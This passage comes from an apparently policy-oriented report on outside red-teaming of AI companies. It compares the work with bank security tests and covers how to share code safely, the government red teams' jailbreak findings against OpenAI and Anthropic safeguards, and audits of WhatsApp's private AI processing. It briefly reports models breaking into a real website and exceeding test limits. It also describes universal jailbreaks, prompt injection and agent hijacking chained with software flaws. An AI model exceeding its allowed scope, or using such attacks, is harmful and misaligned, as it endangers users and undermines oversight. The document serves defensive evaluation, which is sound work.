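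Each scenario has to cover getting in, moving through the systems, and getting out again. The last part is especially important for an AI company because RAND's limit on the output of the secure environment is meant to stop a thief who has already reached the weights. A test that ends when the team reaches the weights would not test that limit.

The attack takes up a fairly small part of the whole exercise.

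| Stage of a bank test | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | Scope, contracts, risk assessment |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks | Attackers and scenarios |
| Test plan | About 2 to 3 weeks | Attack paths, limits, leg-ups |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks | Flags reached or missed |
| Reports and joint review | Up to 10 weeks | Accounts from both sides |
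| Summary and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks | Causes, fixes, deadlines |

A bank that uses its full allowance and runs the shortest permitted attack will take about 15 months, plus the time the regulator needs to check the reports.

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of AI models often get days rather than weeks before a release, and that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-governmental evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest periods Charnock and colleagues describe exceed 20 working days, whereas a bank's red team gets at least 60. The comparison is a little unfair because an evaluator doesn't have to break in, but a week still leaves little time to repair a faulty test or follow up an odd result. Longer access takes up the company's staff time and may interfere with its release schedule, so the deadline often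 depends on factors unrelated to the test.

### Reporting and fixing

The bank's testers deliver a report within four weeks of finishing active testing. It covers the flags they reached and missed, the paths that worked and failed, every leg-up, and the cause of each successful attack. The failed attempts are worth recording because readers can conclude very little from a team's failure to get in unless they know what it tried.

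The defenders then write their own report, which matches entries in their logs to the steps of the attack, and both sides replay the test together. Any step in the testers' report that is missing from the defenders' logs is a gap in detection. The bank would probably miss such gaps if it read only the testers' report. Afterwards the two sides work through anything the testers had no chance to test.

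OpenAI asks its red-teamers to record each finding as a prompt and the model's answer, with a category, a risk rating and often the reasons for the rating. Its staff then decide whether the answer breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and the company makes the final decision. They want red-teaming to come with thresholds set by outsiders and some accountability for the risks it uncovers. Without these, a company can receive a serious finding and classify it as tolerable.

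For each finding, the bank's repair plan gives the underlying cause, the remedy, its priority, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing. The cause matters most. For example, if a team got in through an engineer's unnecessary permissions, removing them closes that route, but other engineers probably have unnecessary permissions too if nobody reviews them.

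### Retesting

The banking rules are weakest at checking whether repairs work. The European Commission requires a plan for fixing each shortcoming, but no separate retest. The joint exercises may revisit a weakness, but they take place within ten weeks of the attack, often before the bank has finished its repairs. The next compulsory test is normally three years away, so until then a regulator may have a complete plan but no evidence from an attack that any of the repairs worked.

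OpenAI's partial remedy for model safeguards is to turn red-teamers' findings into automated tests. After red-teamers found gaps in DALL-E 3's defences against sexual and self-harm images, among others, OpenAI gave their prompts to GPT-4 as examples, and GPT-4 wrote many more. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused the bad requests or rewrote them acceptably. The company can run such a test cheaply on every new version. The test mostly catches variations on known problems, so it could miss a new kind of attack.

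Repairs to a network need retesting by people as well as by automated checks. A check can confirm that an old route is closed, but a skilled attacker will look for a way around the repair.

### Publishing the result

A bank test has no pass or fail. If the bank followed the rules, the regulator issues an attestation that states the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the active phase and whether internal testers took part. The attestation certifies how the test was conducted and is not evidence that the bank is secure, since a bank can receive one even if the testers captured every flag. The detailed findings stay confidential, although regulators may share anonymised lessons.

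OpenAI summarizes outside testing in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, and reviews what the testers want to publish. Ahmad and colleagues list details a developer might disclose: which versions the team tested and when, what it looked for, who the testers were, and examples that influenced decisions. For a whitebox engagement, readers would also need to know what internal access or help from the developer each finding relied on.

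### One-off tests and continuing work

A test before a release has a fixed target, and its findings can still change the company's decision. Red-teamers found a way past DALL-E 2's defences against sexual images, for example, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before launch. But companies also update their models and safeguards after release, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that earlier findings may no longer describe the current system. The ECB likewise calls its tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments", and accepts three years between them because of their cost.

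The release date is also too late a deadline for work on weight security, because someone could steal the model as soon as training has made it worth stealing, which may be months before the public hears of it.

Testers who work with a company continuously can check each change as it happens and confirm repairs without having to relearn the system. But they may come to resemble the internal staff whom the ECB hesitates to use. They may get used to the company's habits and stop questioning them, and the defenders may learn to recognise their work. Small, regular checks may also not match the concentrated effort of a serious attacker, who might spend months on a single route.

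RAND asks for both at SL3. A company could also bring the outside team back after any major change, such as a move to a new data centre, instead of waiting for the next scheduled engagement.

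## How can a company share its design and code safely?

A whitebox red team learns how a company protects its models and where that protection fails. A thief would want the same knowledge, so a company has reason to hesitate before sharing its design and code, even if the test would be useful.

### The case against deep access

Each tester is another person a thief could bribe, trick or hack. In Nevo's illustrative calculation, the chance of at least one leak was about 64 percent when 50 people could read the weights. Ten outsiders with the same access would raise it to 70 percent. At a company where only five employees can read the weights, ten outsiders would raise the chance from about 10 percent to 26 percent. These figures overstate the usual danger, because a red team can read the design without having access to the weights. But they suggest that letting testers in adds the most risk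 at the companies with the tightest security.

Thieves can also attack the testers' employer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates models for several AI companies, reported two incidents that year. In March, an intruder found a researcher's program online with its login check disabled, stole a key to METR's account for public models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own experiments often cause heavy use and odd errors. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to deceive its staff. Around the same time, METR was accidentally exposing a database that held some sensitive model output, but it found no sign that the hackers had obtained any of that output.

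OpenAI (2026) described failures at two more of its outside testers. A mistake in Irregular's test environment gave models access to the internet, and one of them broke into a real website. The UK AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose, and models from OpenAI and another company exceeded the test's limits. Both incidents are evidence that security specialists can lose control of their own test systems, though neither exposed a company's design. OpenAI said it would review how it sets the scope of outside tests and what it expects on isolation, credentials and monitoring.

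The team's findings are also worth stealing. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who study a company's safety classifiers learn how to get past them, and that this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. A list of weaknesses becomes less useful to an attacker as the company repairs them, but a flaw in a network's layout may take months to fix.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because testers still know what they learned from a document after they return it. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Even with only partial technical access, an evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.

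Finally, someone has to supervise the testers. RAND expects an SL3 company to have a security team of at least 24 people, or 5 percent of its staff if that is more. If every two testers needed an escort, ten testers would occupy five people, about a fifth of a 24-person team, for the whole engagement. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. These steps save some time, but the company still needs people who understand the systems well enough to notice when a tester does something unexpected.

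Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks, and note that companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. Those assessments are fairly weak evidence about whitebox work, because most gave outsiders much shallower access.

### RAND's conflicting rules

RAND's benchmark contains the same conflict. The SL3 team may request whatever access helps it test more of the system, but RAND also says at SL3 that no "third-party service" may have access to the weights. That phrase may refer only to outside software and hosting, and not to a visiting team. The SL4 rule is clearer, because it never allows third parties access to the weights or to the isolated server or data centre that holds them. SL4 also includes every SL3 measure, so a company at SL4 must offer its testers any access they ask for but refuse them access to the weights, which a thief would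 want most.

The most sensible reading is that the specific ban overrides the general offer. Outsiders can still do a good deal under it.

| Test by outsiders | At SL3 | At SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the design and code | Yes | Yes, but only in places the company considers secure |
| Attack the interface to the weights | Yes, with an employee's login | Yes, from outside the protected setup |
| Try to break into the building | Yes | Yes, as far as the protected setup |
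| Start beside the weights and try to get data out | Perhaps, under the same limits as employees | No, unless the company builds a copy without real weights |

At SL4, a team that succeeds will reach a boundary it isn't allowed to cross. The contract could require the team to stop there and let the company's staff take the last step. The company could also build a copy of the protected setup, fill it with random numbers instead of weights, and let outsiders start inside. RAND doesn't propose this, although it suggests leaving fake weights as bait for intruders. A copy may lack a mistake in the original, such as a forgotten cable, so employees would have to repeat the tests on the real setup.

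Testers can find problems by reading the design, without any access to the weights. For example, RAND suggests a yearly output limit of 1 percent of the weights' size, and also a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. For a 1-terabyte model, 50 full quotas would add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the weights' size. A company that copied both examples would permit far more output than its yearly limit allows.

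SL3 also requires any supplier whose staff could see sensitive material, including the red team's employer, to have security that matches the company's own. A specialist firm with 20 employees could hardly run the security team of two dozen that RAND expects at SL3. The easiest solution is to keep the material off the firm's computers.

### The RUSI framework

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a more detailed guide to protecting what a company shares. It was published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The researchers consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier AI companies. Google funded the project and has an interest in the result because it decides how much access outsiders get to its own models, although the paper favours giving evaluators meaningful access.

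They rate how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. Reading a model's internals gets a high rating for model theft. Information about the servers and network that run the model is closer to what RAND's team needs. It gets only a medium rating for model theft, but high ratings for stolen credentials and for access that continues after it should have ended. A company that shares its network plans should therefore be especially careful with the logins it gives out with them.

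The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they say some of the threats are hypothetical. The framework also covers people who evaluate models, so it is a rough guide for teams that attack networks.

For each risk, the framework lists technical, procedural and contractual controls and names who is responsible for them. It assigns every technical control to the AI company. This seems incomplete, because both attacks on METR targeted METR's own systems, over which an AI company has little control. The framework partly addresses this by calling for an assessment of the evaluator's security before the company grants access. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for any of this, and described companies' decisions on access as ad hoc.

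### Company premises and secure rooms

A company can keep its documents and code on its own machines if testers work on its premises. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer this arrangement for general-purpose AI (GPAI) but call it "currently unfeasible" because no global authority exists to oversee such visits and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. These obstacles to compulsory international inspections need not stop a company from inviting a team, and Tlaie and Farrell support voluntary visits in the meantime.

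Such visits already happen. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating an accidental cyberattack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Companies have also let outsiders attack their internal systems. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 against the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

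A secure room is a stricter option. RAND's SL3 rules let authorised staff work freely with the weights on a computer that has no outside connections, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. People can take out only what they remember or write down, which is tiny compared with a terabyte of weights. But the room protects trade secrets poorly, because a page of notes may be enough to record the important idea.

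Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms for outside evaluators who need the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest rooms for reading documents and escorts for visitors, both routine in some other industries. These are all proposals for AI companies, not reports of existing practice.

A red team can't do all its work in a sealed room, because it can't attack the live network from there or use its own tools. It could read the code in the room, then attack from somewhere else using notes the company has checked. Escorts can also reveal a secret test to the defenders, so they should come from the small group of employees who already know about it.

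### Remote access without copies

In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this as a case of accidental exposure. Remote access avoids this problem by keeping the weights on the company's servers. The tester sends an instruction, and the servers carry it out and return only the result. The company can also record every request.

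The tester can run only the analyses that the interface allows, and has to trust that it is connected to the right model. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a digital signature to confirm that nobody has swapped or altered the model.

Companies already use the simplest form of remote access, in which testers send questions to an unreleased model and read its answers. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models that year.

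More advanced methods would let outsiders examine a model's internals without seeing the weights. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. Tlaie and Farrell considered it the most promising method in March 2025, but didn't know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, was much further from working on large language models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought such tools needed to become more efficient before companies could rely on them at scale.

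Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would do little for whitebox red-teaming in RAND's sense. A computer can process encrypted weights, but a person has to read source code to understand it. A company can stop testers from downloading the code and record which files they open, but testers who study a design will still learn it.

### Vetting and need-to-know access

Vetting is meant to keep out people who might misuse what they learn. RAND requires background checks on all employees at SL3, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or sensitive systems. A company could reasonably apply the same rule to visiting testers. METR already checks the background and references of the people it hires.

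Vetting protects a company from dishonest testers much more than from careless ones. In February, METR (2026) described its precautions, including a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls on a particular date. METR's key was stolen a month later. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and paid an outside firm to red-team it.

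Need-to-know access limits the damage when someone makes a mistake. At METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". The March theft is some evidence that this works. The researcher whose program was exposed had no access to sensitive models, so the stolen key opened only public ones. The approach has limits, though. METR had meant the database exposed in May to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had put sensitive data there by accident.

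Need-to-know access can seriously hinder a red team. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to request only what their task requires, but a red team finds out what it needs as it works. A company could show the team an index of its systems and documents, release the details on request, and list every refusal in the final report so that readers know which parts nobody tested.

Accounts that close automatically on an agreed date are a less burdensome protection, and they don't hinder the testers unless the work overruns. Charnock and colleagues recommend them, as do Hurel and colleagues.

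### Confidentiality rules

A non-disclosure agreement discourages deliberate leaks, but it can't stop a hacker. Tlaie and Farrell recommend clear penalties and time limits, along with training that includes simulated breaches. METR has new staff practice answering awkward questions. It also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a room's booking screen. Even denying that METR has access to one model can reveal that it has access to another.

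Companies share sensitive material with testers they trust. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of the risk of sabotage by AI models (METR, 2025). Because the review was about sabotage, it is only indirect evidence that a company would be as open about its network defences.

Hurel and colleagues would add duties to destroy data and report breaches, as well as clauses that stop testers from using what they learn to compete with the company. If such a clause also kept testers from working for rival AI companies, it would reduce the risk that they carry know-how from one company to another. But it would also remove experts from an already small pool, including those who had seen the most systems.

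Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality must not weaken whistleblower protections. A tester may find a serious weakness that the company refuses to fix. If the contract forbids all disclosure, the tester can't safely warn a regulator, so the contract needs an exception for that case.

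## What did government teams find when companies opened their safeguards?

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily helped government red teams attack their systems, and each published an account of the work on 12 September 2025. The teams came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The accounts cover three engagements, two of which tested safeguards against misuse, while the third tested the security of an AI product. Neither company describes an attempt to access its model weights.

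### OpenAI's defences against biological misuse

In May 2025, AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and other software for its user, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). AISI continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The work lasted about as long as the attack phase of a European bank test, but OpenAI doesn't give the team's size or hours.

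OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. AISI could also read the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the models that monitor conversations for OpenAI. This reasoning may show why a monitor judged a request to be harmless, which an ordinary user who gets past the monitor cannot see. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so that AISI could test parts of the safeguards separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

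The AISI team included specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI models, and it looked for universal jailbreaks. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and OpenAI built test versions in response to what AISI had found. The European banking rules don't require testers to recheck repairs in this way.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. OpenAI has made two kinds of finding public. AISI used manual work and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks that got past the monitors. It also found configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation.

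The configuration errors are a good reason to test the whole product. Even a classifier that catches every harmful message it receives can't stop messages that never reach it, so a team that tested only the classifier would have missed the problem.

By the end of the summer, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. Its experts could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker who tried the same thing, and that the attacker would eventually lose the account. The loss of the account is a prediction, because OpenAI had switched bans off for the test.

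OpenAI cautions that some of the failures AISI found would be "much more difficult" for a malicious user to discover, because AISI had tools and information that real attackers lack and could keep testing without losing its accounts. This is a fair reason to give those failures less weight as evidence about ordinary attackers. But OpenAI doesn't specify which findings depended on inside access, so outsiders can't tell which ones to discount. An ordinary user might have been able to find some of the configuration errors by accident, for example.

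### Anthropic's classifiers

AISI and CAISI both attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations to block jailbreaks. The classifiers are trained from a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of cooperation that began with consultations and became a continuing partnership. The teams tested several versions, including some that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release, and were in touch with Anthropic every day during critical phases. Anthropic doesn't give dates for the individual tests or a total number of findings.

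The teams received details of the safeguards' architecture, internal reports on how well the safeguards worked, and a list of weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, so they didn't have to spend weeks rediscovering them. They also had the detailed content policy, including specific requests the classifiers should block and the criteria for judging an answer.

Anthropic supplied versions of its models with different amounts of protection, from none to the full set. Testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then work up to the stronger defences. The helpful-only versions also gave testers a standard for judging how harmful an answer obtained by a jailbreak was.

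The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, which showed how close each decision was. An outsider sees only whether a classifier has blocked a message. Anthropic says seeing the scores live sped up the search for weaknesses.

The government teams found weaknesses both before and after Anthropic released the classifiers. Anthropic's examples fall into four broad kinds.

| Kind of weakness | Consequence | Anthropic's response |
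|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, in which planted text misleads a model | Early classifiers could miss harmful content entirely | Patched |
| Harmful content in disguise | Classifiers failed to recognise it | Improved detection and filtering |
| Universal jailbreak that exploited the safeguards' design | Harmful exchanges escaped the standard detection methods | Restructured the safeguards |
| Automated improvement of attacks | A weak universal jailbreak became an effective one | Still using the result to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

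The jailbreak that exploited the design had the largest effect. Anthropic decided that it belonged to a whole class of attacks that the design could not handle, and "fundamentally" restructured the safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The banking rules try to encourage this kind of repair by calling for the cause of each finding. The restructuring also suggests that the testers had found a flaw in the design and not just a mistake in carrying it out. Anthropic doesn't publish before-and-after results, so its account is weak evidence of how much the new design helped.

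The two institutes also questioned Anthropic's wider case for safety, including what evidence it should require, how it monitors a released model, and how fast it can respond to a new attack. Anthropic still considers bug bounties useful, which pay members of the public for reporting flaws. Bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle problems that take deep technical knowledge.

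### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's work with OpenAI in July 2025 dealt with attacks on the user, whereas the biological safeguards protect the public from malicious users. ChatGPT Agent can work on websites where its user has logged in, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to act as that person.

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand the system's architecture before it attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, they would have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

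At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other security measures made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack that makes an AI agent follow an outsider's instructions. The combined attack worked about 50 percent of the time. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

A success rate of 50 percent is high for an attack of this kind. If attempts were independent, an attacker who targeted four users would succeed against at least one about 94 percent of the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of CAISI's report, but it doesn't mention whether CAISI attacked the repaired version.

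The case also suggests that red teams benefit from mixed expertise. A conventional penetration tester might have recorded the two flaws as harmless because neither seemed exploitable, and a specialist in attacks on AI models might never have looked for them. CAISI's team had both kinds of expertise and kept working on the flaws after initially dismissing them.

### Whitebox or greybox?

All three engagements were greybox tests by RAND's definition. The companies shared a lot about how their safeguards were designed, but neither company mentions sharing source code.

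| What the testers received | AISI at OpenAI | AISI and CAISI at Anthropic | CAISI on ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version from before release | Safeguard prototypes | Safeguard prototypes | Early access to the product |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Internal content policy | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Design information | Details of the safeguards | Architecture and known weaknesses | Some understanding of the architecture |
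| Live view of the safeguards | Monitor's reasoning | Classifier scores | Not mentioned |
| Source code | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

It seems unlikely that a company shared code and left it out of a public post, because both posts argue for the value of deep access and list what the testers received in some detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later used the same classification, describing AISI's access to the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies and live feedback from the classifiers as "extensive grey box access".

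The tests of the biological safeguards and of Anthropic's classifiers come closest to whitebox work. They go beyond the lowest level on Charnock and colleagues' scale, at which testers don't see the filters' responses. The ChatGPT Agent engagement was much shallower, and CAISI seems to have learned about the architecture mostly by using the product.

Source code might have made some of the work faster. A team that could read the code and settings of OpenAI's moderation system could have looked there for ways to bypass it, instead of finding them by experiment. Code would have helped less with the classifiers, whose behaviour depends mostly on their weights.

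Although companies gave AISI access to their safeguards, its researchers don't receive information about how companies train and create their leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This would make it hard for them to look for a backdoor that someone had planted during training.

### The companies as their own witnesses

Both September accounts come from the companies whose systems the teams attacked, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies chose which findings to describe and had an interest in showing that they had dealt with them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also published a short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. It confirms that both companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies'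 posts for the results.

The flaws that companies admit in these posts are more convincing than their claims to have fixed them. A company has little reason to invent a jailbreak that forced it to redesign its safeguards, so that finding is probably real, but it benefits from reporting that the repairs worked. The public record would be stronger if the institutes had published how many attacks they tried, how serious each finding was, and which repairs they had checked.

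### Measuring safeguards by the time they take to break

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI measures how long an expert needs to develop a successful attack, because a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one if experts can break every system.

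| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| Different requests to the same model | 10 minutes for non-biological misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Models with open and closed weights | 20 minutes for open weights | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

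AISI's best-known figure is the roughly 40-fold difference between the two models in the first row. An expert used a publicly known weakness to get the older model to comply with 98 percent of the harmful requests. For the newer model, the expert had to invent a complex attack, which worked on 89 percent. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

This comparison is good evidence that at least one company made its biological safeguards much harder to break, but it doesn't establish a general rate of progress because it covers only two unnamed models and one category of misuse. AISI also doesn't specify in its safeguards chapter what inside access the experts had in each test. If they had greater access to the newer model, the true improvement is larger than it looks. AISI warns that its success rates measure whether a model complied, not whether the information was accurate or a novice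 could use it.

The 10-minute figure also excludes the work of discovering the weakness, which someone else had already found and made public. The newer model's seven hours include that work. If someone published that attack too, the next person might need only minutes, until the company fixed it. Expert time therefore measures the effort needed for the first attack much better than the effort needed for later ones.

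The gap between biological and other requests exists because companies have concentrated their strongest monitors on biology, where they can block requests without inconveniencing many legitimate users. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming, gives the same two figures, about 5 hours and about 10 minutes. It warns that a model can look robust in its system card and then produce offensive material for ordinary users soon after release, because the card focused on the best-defended requests.

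Open-weight models are easy to break because attackers run them on their own computers. Attackers can cheaply train away the refusals and leave out any separate monitoring model, and the company can't patch copies it no longer controls. The same is true of a closed model once someone has stolen its weights.

AISI also checked whether safeguards improve simply because models become more capable. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that safeguard strength depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into building and testing safeguards. The correlation can't prove this, but the large differences between companies are consistent with it.

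Even imperfect safeguards may be worth the effort. As the cost of building a model with a given ability falls, less careful developers will eventually be able to offer that ability without safeguards. AISI argues that strong defences on today's best models delay cheap misuse, giving governments and defenders time to prepare.

### Results from 2026

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate more of the work, the hours of expert labour needed to jailbreak a system will become a less reliable measure of its safety.

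AISI also tested safeguards against hacking. In April, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 system card that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

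The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* attributes the same account to AISI, so OpenAI isn't the only source for the failed check. OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. That is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but it doesn't replace the missing test of AISI's.

In May, The New York Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. So Anthropic's redesign had not closed every gap in Claude, although the newspaper doesn't link the gaps to a particular version of the classifiers. That month, AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards.

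In July, OpenAI described the safeguards of its next major model, GPT-5.6, as its "most robust yet". AISI tested them in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and appeared to leave its abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI had reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

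OpenAI blocked the best universal jailbreak its own automated search found, but AISI's experts kept finding other ways through the safeguards. The search used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised processors. OpenAI then tested the jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With the blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 percent for the same model without a jailbreak. The first version of the safeguards cut the jailbroken model's score to 10 percent, and further repairs cut it to zero.

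The hacking results are consistent with the progress AISI measured on biology. Security professionals make many of the same requests as criminals, so a company can't block everything that looks dangerous without hindering legitimate work. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system flagged 94.8 percent of high-risk biological examples but only 80.6 percent of high-risk cybersecurity examples.

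Outside testers' results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, were much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for a serious one. To qualify, a jailbreak had to both unlock behaviour that OpenAI meant to block and leave the model able to do the task. The model itself also seems to have improved. Without its outer safeguards, it resisted 91.5 percent of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the previous family. OpenAI designed those jailbreaks to defeat its earlier models, which makes the gap look larger than it would in a neutral test.

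The private firms' clean result on Astra is hard to compare with AISI's findings on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's section on jailbreak testing for Astra includes no test by AISI. The private firms had "controlled grey-box access" and were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but OpenAI doesn't list the monitor's reasoning among the things they could see, though it had given that reasoning to the private testers of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's internal searches, which had access to the model's own reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. OpenAI put mitigations in place and was still testing them when it published the card. Better safeguards, narrower access and different testers could each explain why the private firms found nothing serious. It would take a more direct comparison to show whether inside access makes the difference.

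In its most recent work on these models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (published 1 December 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the cyber safeguards and gave the models a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models managed to break into it. The test does not measure how well the safeguards work, but it shows that a successful jailbreak of either model could give an attacker far more help than a jailbreak of the models AISI tested in 2025.

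## What do outside tests of company networks show?

RAND wrote its benchmark mainly to protect the networks and servers that hold model weights, but companies have published much less about tests of those systems than about tests of safeguards. No frontier AI company appears to have released an account of outsiders who received its design and code and then tried to steal its weights. Readers therefore can't check how far such a team would get or how long it would take, and in most cases they can't tell whether a company has hired one.

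Companies have a fair reason to say less about their networks, since even a description of repaired flaws may help an intruder work out a network's layout. But this secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a company has tested very little.

The closest published work is about AI services designed to keep users' data secret from the company that runs them. Meta and Google each let outside security firms study the design and code of such a service and publish their conclusions. The firms weren't trying to reach model weights, but they looked for similar failures, such as a server running unapproved software or an employee being able to read data that should stay secret.

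### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. But an AI model has to read a conversation to summarise it, which usually means sending the text to a powerful server. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes Meta's solution of processing the messages in a trusted execution environment (TEE), sealed off even from Meta.

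The seal is one of several protections. Fastly, an outside company, relays each request so that Meta doesn't learn who sent it. The user's phone checks evidence that the server sends about the software it is running, a step called remote attestation. Cloudflare, another outside company, keeps a public log of the software that Meta has signed. According to Meta, the server deletes the messages as soon as it processes them. If the attestation check misses the wrong software, the seal offers little protection, because the phone may be sending messages to a server that doesn't keep them secret.

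Meta hired two security firms to look for such problems before launch. The review by Trail of Bits is the better documented. Six consultants analysed the design, read code and tested the infrastructure, according to the security news site CyberInsider. The firm's full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), divides the system into zones of trust and describes who might attack it and how. This is similar to how a bank's red team chooses its scenarios.

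The consultants reported 28 issues. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a summary page for the same review, lists them by severity.

| Severity | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | The server's evidence about its software came with no guarantee that it was recent |
| Medium | 4 | A change of encryption keys could reveal who had sent a request |
| Low | 4 | The user's device could record sensitive data about the AI's work |
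| Informational | 12 | Someone could single out users in a particular region |

The high-severity example is a weakness in the check's design. Old evidence shows what a server was running in the past, but the phone has to verify what it is running now. A reviewer could miss this problem even after confirming that the encryption was strong and the seal was intact.

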